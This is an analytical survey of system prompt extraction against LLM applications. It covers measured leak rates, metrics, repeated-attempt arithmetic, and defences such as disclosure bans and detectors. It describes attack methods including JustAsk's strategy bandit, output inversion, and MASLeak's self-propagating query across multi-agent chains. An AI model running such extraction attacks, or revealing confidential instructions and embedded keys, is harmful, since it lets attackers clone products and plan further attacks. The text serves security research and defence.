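# Can detection, decoy answers and limits on repeated attempts stop prompt extraction?

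## What is prompt extraction, and what would count as stopping it?

Prompt extraction means recovering an AI application's hidden instructions by questioning it. Some papers call it prompt leaking. Most companies that offer a chatbot or an AI assistant use an existing language model and place their own instructions ahead of everything the user types. These instructions, called the system prompt, set the model's role, its rules, the form of its answers and the tools it may use. Users normally never see them. In 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software weaknesses, gave the problem its own entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, and advised against treating the prompt as a secret. The 2026 edition renamed the entry "hidden context exposure". According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new name covers any behind-the-scenes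 text that an attacker can read back.

Developers have two main reasons to worry about prompt extraction. First, the prompt may be most of the product. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) point out in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that anyone who has the prompt of a service built on a public model can essentially replicate the service. Second, a prompt describes the application's defences. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat extraction as reconnaissance for later attacks in *Just Ask*, since someone who knows the conditions under which a model relaxes a rule can write a request that meets them.

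### Why the model can repeat its instructions

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes how a chat is turned into such a sequence. The application keeps a list of messages, each labelled "system", "user" or "assistant", and a template joins them into one sequence before the model runs. In one example, the system message is an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat. The model receives both messages as a single run of text, with markers showing where each one begins and ends and a final marker showing that the assistant's answer comes next. In larger applications, the sequence also includes earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the output of tools.

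Commercial models have worked in much the same way. When Anthropic released Claude 2.1, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) read its instructions and was somewhat surprised that the system prompt was just the text before the first human message. Anthropic promised only that the model would follow that text more closely.

Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the process as a formula. Let s be the system prompt, q the user's query and r₁, r₂, … the tokens of the answer. Then

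P(r₁, …, r_T | s, q) = ∏ₜ P(rₜ | s, q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Every token of the answer depends on s as well as on q. This dependence makes a system prompt work, but it also makes the prompt extractable, because the formula doesn't distinguish between following the instructions and quoting them. A model can't follow a rule without access to its words. Unless the developer adds an outside check, only the model's tendency to decline keeps the prompt from the user, and that tendency varies with how the user asks.

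The role markers give only limited protection. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer where a piece of text comes from more by how it sounds than by its label. Zhang and colleagues had already seen the practical result in 2023, when they attacked eleven models. Some of these joined the prompt and query together, while others, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had a separate slot for the system prompt. The attack still recovered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens, in order, for 87.5% of prompts on GPT-3.5 and 86.0% on GPT-4.

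### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can do

People often confuse extraction with prompt injection and jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that writers say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, injection is an attack on an application that joins untrusted user input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside the model. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, instead sort the attacks by goal. The goal of injection is to override the application's instructions, that of jailbreaking is to get around restrictions on behaviour, and that of extraction is to learn the hidden instructions. An attacker may use injection or jailbreak techniques to extract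 a prompt, but achieving one of these goals does not show that the attacker has achieved another.

Most defences against injection assume that the user is the victim, for example of a command hidden in a web page. In extraction the user is the attacker, and may appear to be making a harmless request to see earlier text again. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading injection detector flagged 38.3% of a collection of extraction queries.

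In the usual threat model, meaning the assumptions about what each side can do, the attacker sends queries a₁, …, a_k to a service, collects the answers and assembles a guess g at its secret prompt. Zhang and colleagues write the service as f_p(q) = LM(p, q), a language model that receives the secret prompt p together with the query q. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Zhang and colleagues allowed about 100 queries, which cost less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4. Yang and colleagues set no limit. Nayan and colleagues add that the attacker may revise each query in light of earlier answers and refusals, and may mix in innocent ones. They also favor the defender by assuming that it can tie all the queries to one session, and they leave out attackers who work through several accounts.

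Limits on what the user can see have become more important with agents, which are applications that act by clicking, typing or calling other software. An agent's user may see only its actions, not the model's own text. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* by passing on only the final answer, without the reasoning or the records of tool use. A standard attack did worse under this restriction, and also did worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000.

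### Measuring a leak

Papers measure leaks differently, and the amount of leakage they report depends on the measure. The strictest measure, exact match, requires the answer to be identical to the system prompt. Substring match allows extra text around a complete copy. Zhang and colleagues use a looser version of exact match, which requires every sentence of the prompt to appear somewhere in the attacker's guess. N-gram overlap measures shared runs of n consecutive words, so it can detect fragments. Another common score, Rouge-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Zhang and colleagues divide the length of that series by the length of the prompt and count a result of 90% or more as a leak.

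Semantic similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning, regardless of their wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A score closer to 1 means the texts are more similar. Das and colleagues count an attack as successful if it scores at least 0.9.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a hotel chatbot's system prompt is "You are a booking assistant for a hotel. Never offer a discount above 15 percent." When questioned, the chatbot answers, "I handle room reservations for a hotel, and the largest price cut I may give is 15 percent." The attacker now has all the useful information in the prompt. Suppose another attempt returns the original text with "Never" changed to "Always". The counts below were worked out by hand, and the entries for semantic similarity are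 expectations, since the score depends on the embedding model.

| Measure | Paraphrased answer | Copy with "Always" for "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No |
| Substring match | No | No |
| Three-word runs of the prompt that reappear | 1 of 13 (8%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Prompt words that reappear in order | 5 of 15 (33%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Semantic similarity | Probably high | Probably high, though the rule is wrong |

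The paraphrase reveals the secret, but it doesn't count as a match on any measure of wording. The altered copy passes the 90% threshold even though it reverses the one valuable rule.

Zheng and colleagues extracted the instructions of a component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and compared them with the text that others had recovered by taking the software apart. The wording differed, but both versions contained the same ban on changing files, and the similarity score was 0.94. Li and colleagues show that similar wording can also carry the opposite meaning. They took an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings, and inserted refusals that reversed its meaning. This version scored 84.00 out of 100 on Rouge-L, while a faithful rewrite in a different format scored 27.27.

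Semantic scores can mislead too. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, one older attack on a stock-control bot obtained only a blank stock report and a request for a product number. The result still scored 82.91 out of 100 for sentence-level similarity to the bot's prompt, presumably because the blank report repeated the format laid down there. A high score therefore does not guarantee that anyone learned the instructions, and a defence can look better or worse depending on which score its designers picked.

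For this reason, several papers test what an extracted prompt can do. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, define "soft" extraction by how well the recovered prompt works on the original's task. Li and colleagues run the same ordinary queries with the real and the recovered prompt and compare the answers. They also measure how much the recovered prompt raises the success rate of a later injection attack. Even the weakest extraction method they tried raised it by 6.67 percentage points. Testing what the prompt can do seems the most informative approach, since it comes closest to measuring the harm a developer fears, but it is laborious and most studies of defences do not use it.

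### How often real applications leak

The largest field measurement comes from Yang and colleagues at Zhejiang University, who also built a benchmark of defences. They chose 200 applications, varied in popularity, function and category, from each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. They took their queries from public collections in the security community, so the attack required no special skill. They sent each query ten times because a model's answers vary from run to run.

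Verification was the hard part because outsiders can't look up the true prompts. Where a developer had left contact details, the researchers asked whether the output was the system prompt. Otherwise, they required text with consistent meaning in at least seven of the ten runs, and two researchers then had to confirm the leak independently from the logs. This procedure screens out one-off inventions, but it could still accept a plausible prompt that a model invents consistently. The results also don't measure how often prompts were copied word for word, because the text only had to be consistent in meaning.

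The share of applications that leaked ranged from 81% on the best platform to 93.5% on the worst. Across all six platforms, 1,064 of 1,200 applications leaked, or about 89%. Even if the verification accepted a fair number of false leaks, we could still conclude that most deployed applications reveal their instructions in response to publicly known queries.

About 52% of the leaking applications had prompts that forbade disclosure, so such bans often fail. This doesn't show that bans are useless, because the prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak stayed hidden, and it is unknown how many of them also contained a ban.

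Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, in enough detail for someone to clone it. Other contents were rarer:

- 5.1% exposed workflow details, such as the names of tools and the inputs they take.
- 4.7% exposed material from the application's private documents.
- 2.9% contained personal information about the developer, in some cases a home address.
- 1.6% contained access secrets such as keys to outside services.
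- 0.8% exposed internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and injection.

Prompt extraction typically exposes the instructions behind a product. Severe losses are uncommon, but they do occur. A popular travel planner included its key to the Amap mapping service in its prompt, and anyone who extracted the prompt could have run up usage on that key. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers.

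All six vendors acknowledged the reports but did not agree on how serious the problem is. Alibaba and Baidu rated it a medium-severity vulnerability and paid or credited the finders under their bounty schemes, while the other four assigned no formal rating. OpenAI says in its published policy that safety problems in a model are a poor fit for bug bounties because they are not separate bugs that someone can directly fix. The researchers also wrote to 368 developers, many of whom were surprised that users could access the prompt.

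### Four things "winning" could mean

The most demanding goal is that the prompt never leaks, in any form, however long the attacker tries. No experiment can show that a defence achieves this. If a defence lets nothing through in 300 independent attempts, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. Nayan and colleagues, whose own defence scored very well in their tests, state that a reduction in measured leakage does not prove confidentiality. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Reduce prompt leak*, says that "no method is foolproof" and that attempts at leak-proofing can make the model worse at its job. Even normal use can reveal part of a prompt. A hotel chatbot that grants a 15 percent discount and refuses 16 discloses its discount rule by following it. Preventing every leak would therefore require a prompt with no visible effect on the answers, so a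 sensible version of the goal can only be that questioning reveals nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals.

A developer might aim only to stop word-for-word copies, which exact match, substring match and n-gram overlap can detect. That is enough for some purposes. Someone who sells prompts on a marketplace may care about the text itself, and a stolen key is useless if half its characters are wrong. But this goal leaves out most of what leaks in practice. Of the 41 commercial models that Zheng and colleagues questioned, only one (2%) returned verbatim text. Another 29% gave detailed rules in other words, and 68% gave only a basic identity and generic guidelines. A defence could block every literal copy and still let users extract the hotel's discount policy in other words.

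A defence could also count as successful if it made extracting the prompt cost more than the prompt is worth, even if a determined person could still get it. Zhang and colleagues paid less than a dollar per prompt. A defence that multiplied the necessary queries by a hundred would still leave the bill under $100, assuming cost rises roughly in proportion. That might deter someone curious about a persona, but hardly a competitor who wants to copy a profitable product. A prompt is also worth less to steal if it contains no keys or private documents.

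Finally, a leak may do the attacker little good because the defender notices it or the attacker cannot trust it. To detect leaks, a defender can plant a canary, a unique string or credential whose appearance or use reveals the leak. The travel planner's developer had no canary and learned of the exposed key from strangers. A defender can also create distrust by showing a suspected attacker a decoy prompt, which is a false system prompt. The attacker has no original to compare it with, so attackers ask in many ways and check whether the answers agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to do this, and its high-confidence verdicts were right more than 90% of the time on nearly every system they examined. Those systems, however, were not set up to deceive attackers. Agreement between answers does not guarantee accuracy, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge of their own similar check,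 and a false prompt that came back the same way every time would pass.

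## What does an attacker gain by trying again?

An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, so a defence that blocks nearly all single queries may still do little against a persistent attacker, who makes many attempts at the same target. How much the defence helps depends on whether later attempts have a real chance of succeeding where earlier ones failed.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

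Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

As an invented example, suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts, so p = 1%. The chance that it stops 300 attempts in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker has a 95% chance of getting the prompt. With 69 attempts, the odds are even. If the defender cuts p to 0.1%, 300 attempts give the attacker only a 26% chance, but about 3,000 attempts bring it back to 95%. At the price Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito paid in 2023, 3,000 queries would cost less than $30.

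The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones rarely are. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a query that fails once may succeed the next time. But if training has taught the model to refuse a certain kind of request, it will probably do so again. Suppose one approach in 100 always works against a particular application and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one approach at random and repeats it 300 times has a 1% chance of success, the same as after a single attempt. Picking at random before each of the 300 attempts raises the chance to 95%.

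Targets also differ in how easily they leak. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated tries by language models at a set of problems. On any single problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. Averaged over all the problems, that chance falls much more slowly, because some problems have a tiny success rate on each try. The same would hold for prompt extraction. If half of all applications leaked their prompts on 2% of attempts and the other half never leaked, the average attempt would succeed 1% of the time, but 300 attempts on each application would extract only about half of the prompts.

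An adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt based on earlier answers, can also raise p from one attempt to the next. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures this effect for prompt injection rather than extraction. The researchers attacked seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks each, revising the injected instruction until it worked or they had made 64 attempts. The table compares some of their results with what the formula predicts from the first attempt. These predictions are illustrative and do not come from the study.

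| Agent's model | Success at first attempt | Predicted for 64 independent attempts | Measured with up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

The formula can underestimate or overestimate an attacker's success. Against Kimi K2, revision succeeded far more often than luck would explain. Against Sonnet 5, it succeeded far less often, presumably because the early successes came from a few vulnerable tasks and most of the others resisted extraction. A defender who knows only the first-attempt rate can't tell which case applies.

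Repeated attempts have also produced large gains in extraction experiments. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites one in which several rounds of questioning raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%. The survey also links leakage to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user.

### From a better query to a better choice of query

The first automated attacks were designed around writing one good query. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adjusted a query on a stand-in model that the attacker controlled until that model was as likely as possible to output its own prompt, then sent the query to the real target. The query also asked for the answer in an altered form that the attacker could convert back. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the queries, rewarding it for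 those that drew out private text.

Both methods do most of their learning before they query the target. Zheng and colleagues tested how well this learning transfers across four models, using the same known prompt of 1,168 tokens and allowing each attack three attempts. PLeak's similarity to the true prompt fell from 0.766 on DeepSeek V3 to 0.454 on GPT-4o. Raccoon, a collection of handwritten queries, fell from 0.950 to 0.701. Their own system, JustAsk, which adapts to the target, fell only from 0.752 to 0.727. Raccoon was clearly the better attack on DeepSeek V3, so adapting to the target helped mainly where the fixed queries were less effective.

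### How JustAsk decides what to try next

JustAsk grew out of an experiment with Claude Code. Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code for its own system prompt and those of its subagents, the helpers that handle parts of a job. Claude Code disclosed its own prompt immediately. The subagents refused, but disclosed theirs when the researchers told Claude Code to use an extraction strategy on them. This suggested that a programming agent could run the whole attack with only ordinary chat access to the target.

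The agent starts with 28 strategies. Fourteen need a single message, such as a request in an unusual format or another language, a claim of authority, or a request that the model reflect on how it works. The other fourteen take several messages, for example by building up from small requests to larger ones or by doing ordinary tasks first. Some strategies exploit gaps in training, because a model may not recognise a familiar request in an unfamiliar form. Others exploit the conflict between the model's helpfulness and its caution. Zheng and colleagues wrote all 28 by hand, and the list stays fixed during an attack, but they call the system "self-evolving" because its choice among the strategies changes.

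To choose, JustAsk gives every strategy s a score and picks the highest:

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c√(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the strategy's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times JustAsk has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c is a constant, √2 in these experiments. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The first term favours strategies that have worked. The second is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as JustAsk tries a strategy more often. Suppose JustAsk has made ten attempts. A strategy that worked in two of six trials scores 0.33 + 0.88 = 1.21. One that failed in its only trial scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so JustAsk tries it again.

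JustAsk's bonus for less-tried options may matter more than what it learns from earlier attempts. In the published pseudocode, the attack stops at its first success, and until then every success rate is zero. Taken literally, this means JustAsk just picks whatever it has tried least. Some runs did continue after a success. The log for Microsoft's Phi-4 shows ten attempts, although the second had succeeded.

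After choosing a strategy, the agent writes and sends a suitable message, then continues the conversation if the strategy calls for it. The agent can't see the true prompt, so it judges an answer by how closely it agrees with other answers. It measures the semantic similarity between two answers obtained with the same strategy, then between answers obtained with different strategies. The average of these two scores is the consistency score, and 0.7 or more counts as a successful extraction. For GPT-5.2-codex, for example, the scores were 0.846 and 0.809, which average to about 0.83. The agent then updates the strategy's record with the outcome and chooses a strategy again.

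### What it recovered

Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk against 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts on each. They reached the models through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface. All 41 passed the 0.7 threshold, after an average of 2.8 turns (a turn is one message and its answer). The 12 models with private weights took 4.8 turns on average, the 23 with downloadable weights took 2.4, and the six community-modified models took 1.3.

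The first attempt succeeded on 85% of the models, so a defence that waits for repeated attempts would have come too late for them. Nayan and colleagues, who study how to detect sequences of extraction queries, also note that a direct attack may need only one turn. The models that resisted longest were mostly from OpenAI's GPT family. Extraction from GPT-5.2-codex took an 11-turn conversation that moved from general talk about AI design to questions about the model's own rules.

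An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, shows more clearly how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Zheng and colleagues attacked Claude Sonnet 4, this time with a known system prompt, and recorded the highest similarity to that prompt within three, five and ten attempts.

| Method | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no strategies | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
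| One strategy repeated | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Strategies picked at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| JustAsk's guided choice | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

The unguided agent gained nothing from seven more attempts, and repeating a single strategy gained almost nothing. Varying the strategy helped more, with random choice eventually reaching 0.867 and guided choice reaching it in half as many attempts. With only three attempts, however, the plain request did better than all of these approaches, so varying the strategy helps only an attacker who can try more often.

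These results come from one target model. In a wider test, Zheng and colleagues compared guided and unguided agents on six models, running each three times with five attempts. Guidance improved the score on five of the six, by 26% on Llama 4 Scout but only about 6% on Kimi K2.5, and made it about 7% worse on Mistral Large. Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Guided persistence seems to help, but how much depends heavily on the target.

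The team also attacked five finished products, with 15 attempts each. JustAsk scored 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI, 0.680 on Perplexity Sonar, 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, 0.669 on Copilot CLI and 0.621 on Cursor's agent. Its average was 0.703, against 0.606 for Raccoon and 0.503 for PLeak. Adding Raccoon's queries to JustAsk's list of strategies raised its average to 0.724. The comparison is most reliable for Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, because their prompts are in public source code. In a separate test, instructions that warned a model about these attacks lowered the scores but did not stop the leakage.

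### Does "100% success" survive a closer look?

The 100% success rate depends on the threshold. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.7 after examining how scores were distributed, and the lowest score among the 41 models was 0.715. At a threshold of 0.75 the success rate would be 90.2%, at 0.80 it would be 73.2%, and at 0.85 it would be 46.3%, or 19 models. Five models scored below 0.7 on agreement between different strategies, but passed because that score was averaged with a higher one for agreement between repeated answers to the same strategy. Agreement between strategies is the harder test, since a model may well repeat an invented answer when the same strategy is used again.

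Most recoveries also did not contain the prompt's actual text. Only xAI's Grok returned it word for word. The 11-turn conversation with GPT-5.2-codex ended in a request for a "fictional" template, which the researchers took to mirror the real prompt. In their summary for general readers at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zheng and colleagues wrote more cautiously that JustAsk recovered the instructions "nearly every time".

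A more basic problem is that there may have been no hidden prompt to recover. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt in its Claude apps do not apply to the Claude API, the interface that developers' programs use. Developers who use the API supply their own instructions. If a researcher sends only a question, and neither the model's maker nor the service in between adds anything, the model has no system prompt. It can still describe how it behaves, because training shaped that behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 shared its principles with JustAsk but denied having a document to quote.

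Much of the recovered material could have come from training in this way. Of the 46 prompts that Zheng and colleagues analysed, five of them from Claude Code, 96% mentioned avoiding harm and 91% mentioned being helpful. Stronger evidence is that 11 of the 41 models gave the wrong developer's name. Answers from StepFun's Step3 identified it as a DeepSeek model under three strategies, an OpenAI model under a fourth and a StepFun model under a fifth. StepFun's own instructions probably did not say all of this, yet Step3's consistency score of 0.770 counted as a success.

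Zheng and colleagues tested their check and found that consistency correlated strongly (0.94) with similarity to the true prompt. But at least in their tests of defences, they built the "true" prompts from identities and guidelines that models had already described, so a model could match much of such a prompt without reading it.

The stronger evidence comes from systems whose real prompts outsiders can inspect. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, and JustAsk's version of the one for Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the published text, with the right tags and product details. Its version of Claude Code's prompt scored 0.94 against the tool's decompiled instructions. Claude Code's source code then leaked in March 2026, and the project's website, JustAsk (2026), reports that extractions made in January matched it by 85–95%. One extraction missed little more than a single banned command. Another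 missed two whole sections and about 40% of the detailed rules on code style, and an attacker without the source would have had no way of noticing.

So JustAsk can recover real prompts in considerable detail, but the 41-model result doesn't show how often it does. The field study by Yang and colleagues is a better guide to that, because the applications it tested did run on developers' instructions.

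### Inferring the prompt from ordinary answers

An attacker can also learn a prompt without ever asking about it. Since the prompt affects every answer, a large enough collection of answers carries information about it. Researchers call the attempt to work backwards from output to input "language model inversion". Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, did this with answers to harmless questions. (Their first author is not the Zhang of the 2023 study with Carlini and Ippolito.)

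Their attack, output2prompt, collects 64 short answers by asking the application four ordinary questions, each of which calls for 16 items. The questions cover what the application is, what users can ask it, when it is useful and how it differs from ChatGPT. A second, much smaller language model then reads the answers y₁, …, yₙ and generates the prompt x that most plausibly produced them, according to a learned distribution

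p(x | y₁, …, yₙ; θ)

where θ stands for the small model's parameters. To train it, the researchers needed many prompts with known answers. They took names and descriptions from OpenAI's GPT Store, had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt for each, and used 25,000 of the results. The small model encodes each answer separately instead of comparing every word with every word in all the others. This makes memory use grow in proportion to the number of answers rather than to its square, and training took about four hours on one graphics processor.

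On synthetic prompts like those in training, the reconstructions scored 98.1 out of 100 for semantic similarity. On real prompts from the GPT Store, they scored 89.9 for similarity but only 6.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words. GPT-4o classified 65.5% of these reconstructions as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the original prompts. The attack therefore recovers the gist of a prompt but rarely its wording, and the gist may be enough to clone a simple application.

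More answers help only up to a point. In a related test on users' prompts, going from 64 answers to 256 raised BLEU from 56.8 to 57.7, while semantic similarity fell from 96.8 to 96.5. Further answers to the same questions mostly repeat information that the attacker already has. Some instructions may not show up in the answers, however many the attacker collects. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a bot that acts as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, and then acts as a futurist. Unless someone happens to type the keyword, the answers reveal only the historian. Likewise, a hotel chatbot's general description of its services would not reveal its discount limit.

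Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov argue that detectors and filters can't stop output2prompt, because none of its queries look different from normal use. This seems right for recovering an application's general purpose, but is much less convincing for recovering long, detailed prompts. Li and colleagues tried output2prompt on 150 prompts, including real ones of more than 4,000 tokens. On average, it recovered 0.34% of a prompt's key terms, such as names, technical terms and constraints.

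An attacker willing to ask more pointed questions did better. Li and colleagues' own attack, ExtraHerO, recovered 30.89% of the key terms. It begins with a template of what system prompts usually contain and works through the parts in turn, comparing each answer with its draft to decide what to ask next. It also measures what the latest attempt added:

gain = (new words in the draft) / (distinct words in the previous draft)

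ExtraHerO stops when the gain stays low and the comparisons keep giving the same direction. If the direction stays the same but new words keep appearing, it treats those words as probably invented and restarts from a different angle. Its results varied widely. Among agents that show users only their actions, it recovered 77% of the key terms from MobileAgent, which operates a phone, but 4% from SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions.

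Later work on inversion differs mainly in what the attacker must have. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recover hidden system messages from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. These probabilities reveal much more than the chosen words do, but many services don't provide them. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) works from plain text instead, and assumes that, for system prompts, the attacker can keep collecting answers produced under the same hidden instructions. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained an inverse model from scratch on text generated by the target to predict the previous token instead of the next. They report better word-level reconstruction than earlier methods, but note that many different prompts can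 lead to similar responses. Any of these prompts would be enough for an attacker who only wants to reproduce the application's behaviour, but an attacker who wants the original text may have no way to tell which one it is.

### Applications with several agents

Some applications divide a job among several agents, each with its own system prompt, and show the user only the last one's output. This ought to make extraction harder, because the attacker can't question the agents in the middle. *MASLeak* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an idea from computer worms to get around this. Its query tells each agent to reveal its instructions and pass them on, along with the query itself and whatever the agent received from earlier ones. The query also includes material from the application's field so that it looks like part of the job. If every agent complies, the final output contains the instructions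 of the whole chain.

Wang and colleagues built 810 test applications covering 30 tasks and ran them on four language models. They report success rates of 87% for system prompts and task instructions, and 92% for the system's architecture (the number of agents and their connections). An attack took 8.7 queries on average. The 87% appears to be a similarity score rather than a share of successful attacks, since the average scores on GPT-4o were 0.853 for system prompts and 0.890 for task instructions. The reconstruction contained the complete system prompt, which is a stricter test, 72% of the time on GPT-4o and 52% on Qwen-2.5-72B.

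JustAsk used repeated attempts to search for a working strategy. Wang and colleagues instead queried each target several times and kept what the answers had in common, which removed most of the invented material. When attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, the recovered system prompts had an average similarity of 0.991. The researchers also rebuilt the applications from the stolen parts. On a five-point quality scale, the GPT-4o originals scored 3.94 and the copies 3.82.

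In this setting, existing attacks scored below 0.1 on an overall scale from 0 to 1, even after the researchers added instructions to pass the query along. Guessing from a description of the application scored 0.182, and MASLeak scored 0.743. MASLeak averaged 0.792 on ten public applications built with CrewAI, a framework for such systems, and 0.814 on ten that recruited experts built for the commercial platform Coze. It clearly failed on some applications, including one for screenplay writing, where it scored 0.227. The study leaves out systems in which a central manager decides during the job which agent acts next.

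A defender can break the attack at several points in the chain. On GPT-4o, the attack mostly failed because the model refused, while weaker models tended to lose the stolen text before it reached the end. When agents summarised long messages before passing them on, the share of task instructions recovered in full fell from 73% to 43%. Adding protective instructions or markers to every agent cut MASLeak's overall score from 0.743 to between 0.454 and 0.498. A detector that checked whether an agent could still follow a simple test instruction caught 26.6% of attacks. Protecting every agent also raised average response time to 2.1 times its previous level.

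## How well does hardening the prompt hold up?

Prompt hardening means changing a system prompt so that the model is less likely to reveal it. Developers usually add an instruction that forbids disclosure. Some researchers instead replace the readable text with trained numbers that have a similar effect on the model, but this usually requires control of the model itself, which most developers don't have.

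### Forbidding disclosure

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues judged bans on revealing the prompt inadequate because they had extracted supposedly secret system messages from Claude and Bing Chat. About half of the leaking applications in the field study by Yang and colleagues also had a ban. Measuring how much a ban helps, though, requires attacking the same prompt with and without one.

Zheng and colleagues used JustAsk to test prompt hardening on four models that were among the strongest at the start of 2026. They gave each model a known system prompt in three versions. The first had no protection, and the second added a sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The third added about 2,500 characters describing the attacks JustAsk uses, along with a fixed refusal for the model to give whenever it recognised one. The scores measure how similar in meaning the extracted text is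 to the real prompt.

| Model | No defence | Simple ban | List of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The ban lowered similarity by 6.0% on average, and the list by 18.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 apparently leaked slightly more with the ban, but the difference of 0.016 is smaller than the usual variation between runs in the team's other experiments.

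Zheng and colleagues call 18.4% the practical upper bound for this kind of protection when a developer can reach the model only through an API. Testing against one list of attacks can't establish an upper bound, because different protective wording might do better. *PSM* (2025) treats the choice of wording as an optimisation problem, using a language model to search for a version of the prompt that leaks less while keeping the application useful. The search needs no access to the target model's internals.

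The experiment also measured only leakage. JustAsk's attacks include requests for translations and for answers in particular formats, which ordinary users make all the time. A model warned about such requests might refuse some harmless ones, and a developer would want to know how many before adding 2,500 characters to every conversation.

### A score without a baseline

A similarity of 0.587 is hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues take any score above 0.5 as a sign that attackers can still extract substantial information. But the researchers built these prompts from models' descriptions of themselves, so a model that ignored its system prompt could produce much the same text.

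The published scores are compatible with either a weak defence or a very strong one, because they don't include the score of an answer that leaks nothing. The researchers could have estimated that baseline by attacking each model with no system prompt and comparing the results with the same text. If, for illustration, such answers scored 0.50, the undefended models leaked 0.219 above the baseline and the models with the list leaked 0.087 above it, so the list removed about 60% of the real leak instead of 18%. If the baseline were 0.587, the list would have removed all of the leak on average.

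The baseline is probably well above zero. When Li and colleagues made direct requests to six agents that operate phones, browsers and computers, they recovered none of the prompts' key terms, yet the output scored between 52.60 and 62.86 out of 100 for sentence-level similarity to the prompts. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from JustAsk, which used a different embedding model, but they show that a score above 0.5 can reflect little more than a shared topic.

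A planted secret would make a cleaner test, because an exact string either appears in the answer or doesn't. Zheng and colleagues put API keys and tokens in the prompts in earlier versions of the experiment, but dropped them because they "proved impractical to extract" and rarely appear in real system prompts. So the models may have protected exact strings much better than their similarity scores suggest. But relying on that would be unwise, because *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a capture-the-flag study in which the attacker tries to extract a hidden secret, reports leaks from most of the models it tested.

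### When a plain instruction works

Bans look far better in other experiments. Das and colleagues built a test framework called SPE-LLM and attacked five models with three kinds of handwritten query. One gave the model step-by-step directions, another gave it examples of the desired answer, and the third hid the request between harmless questions. The prompts they tried to extract came from three public collections, two of short prompts and one of longer ones.

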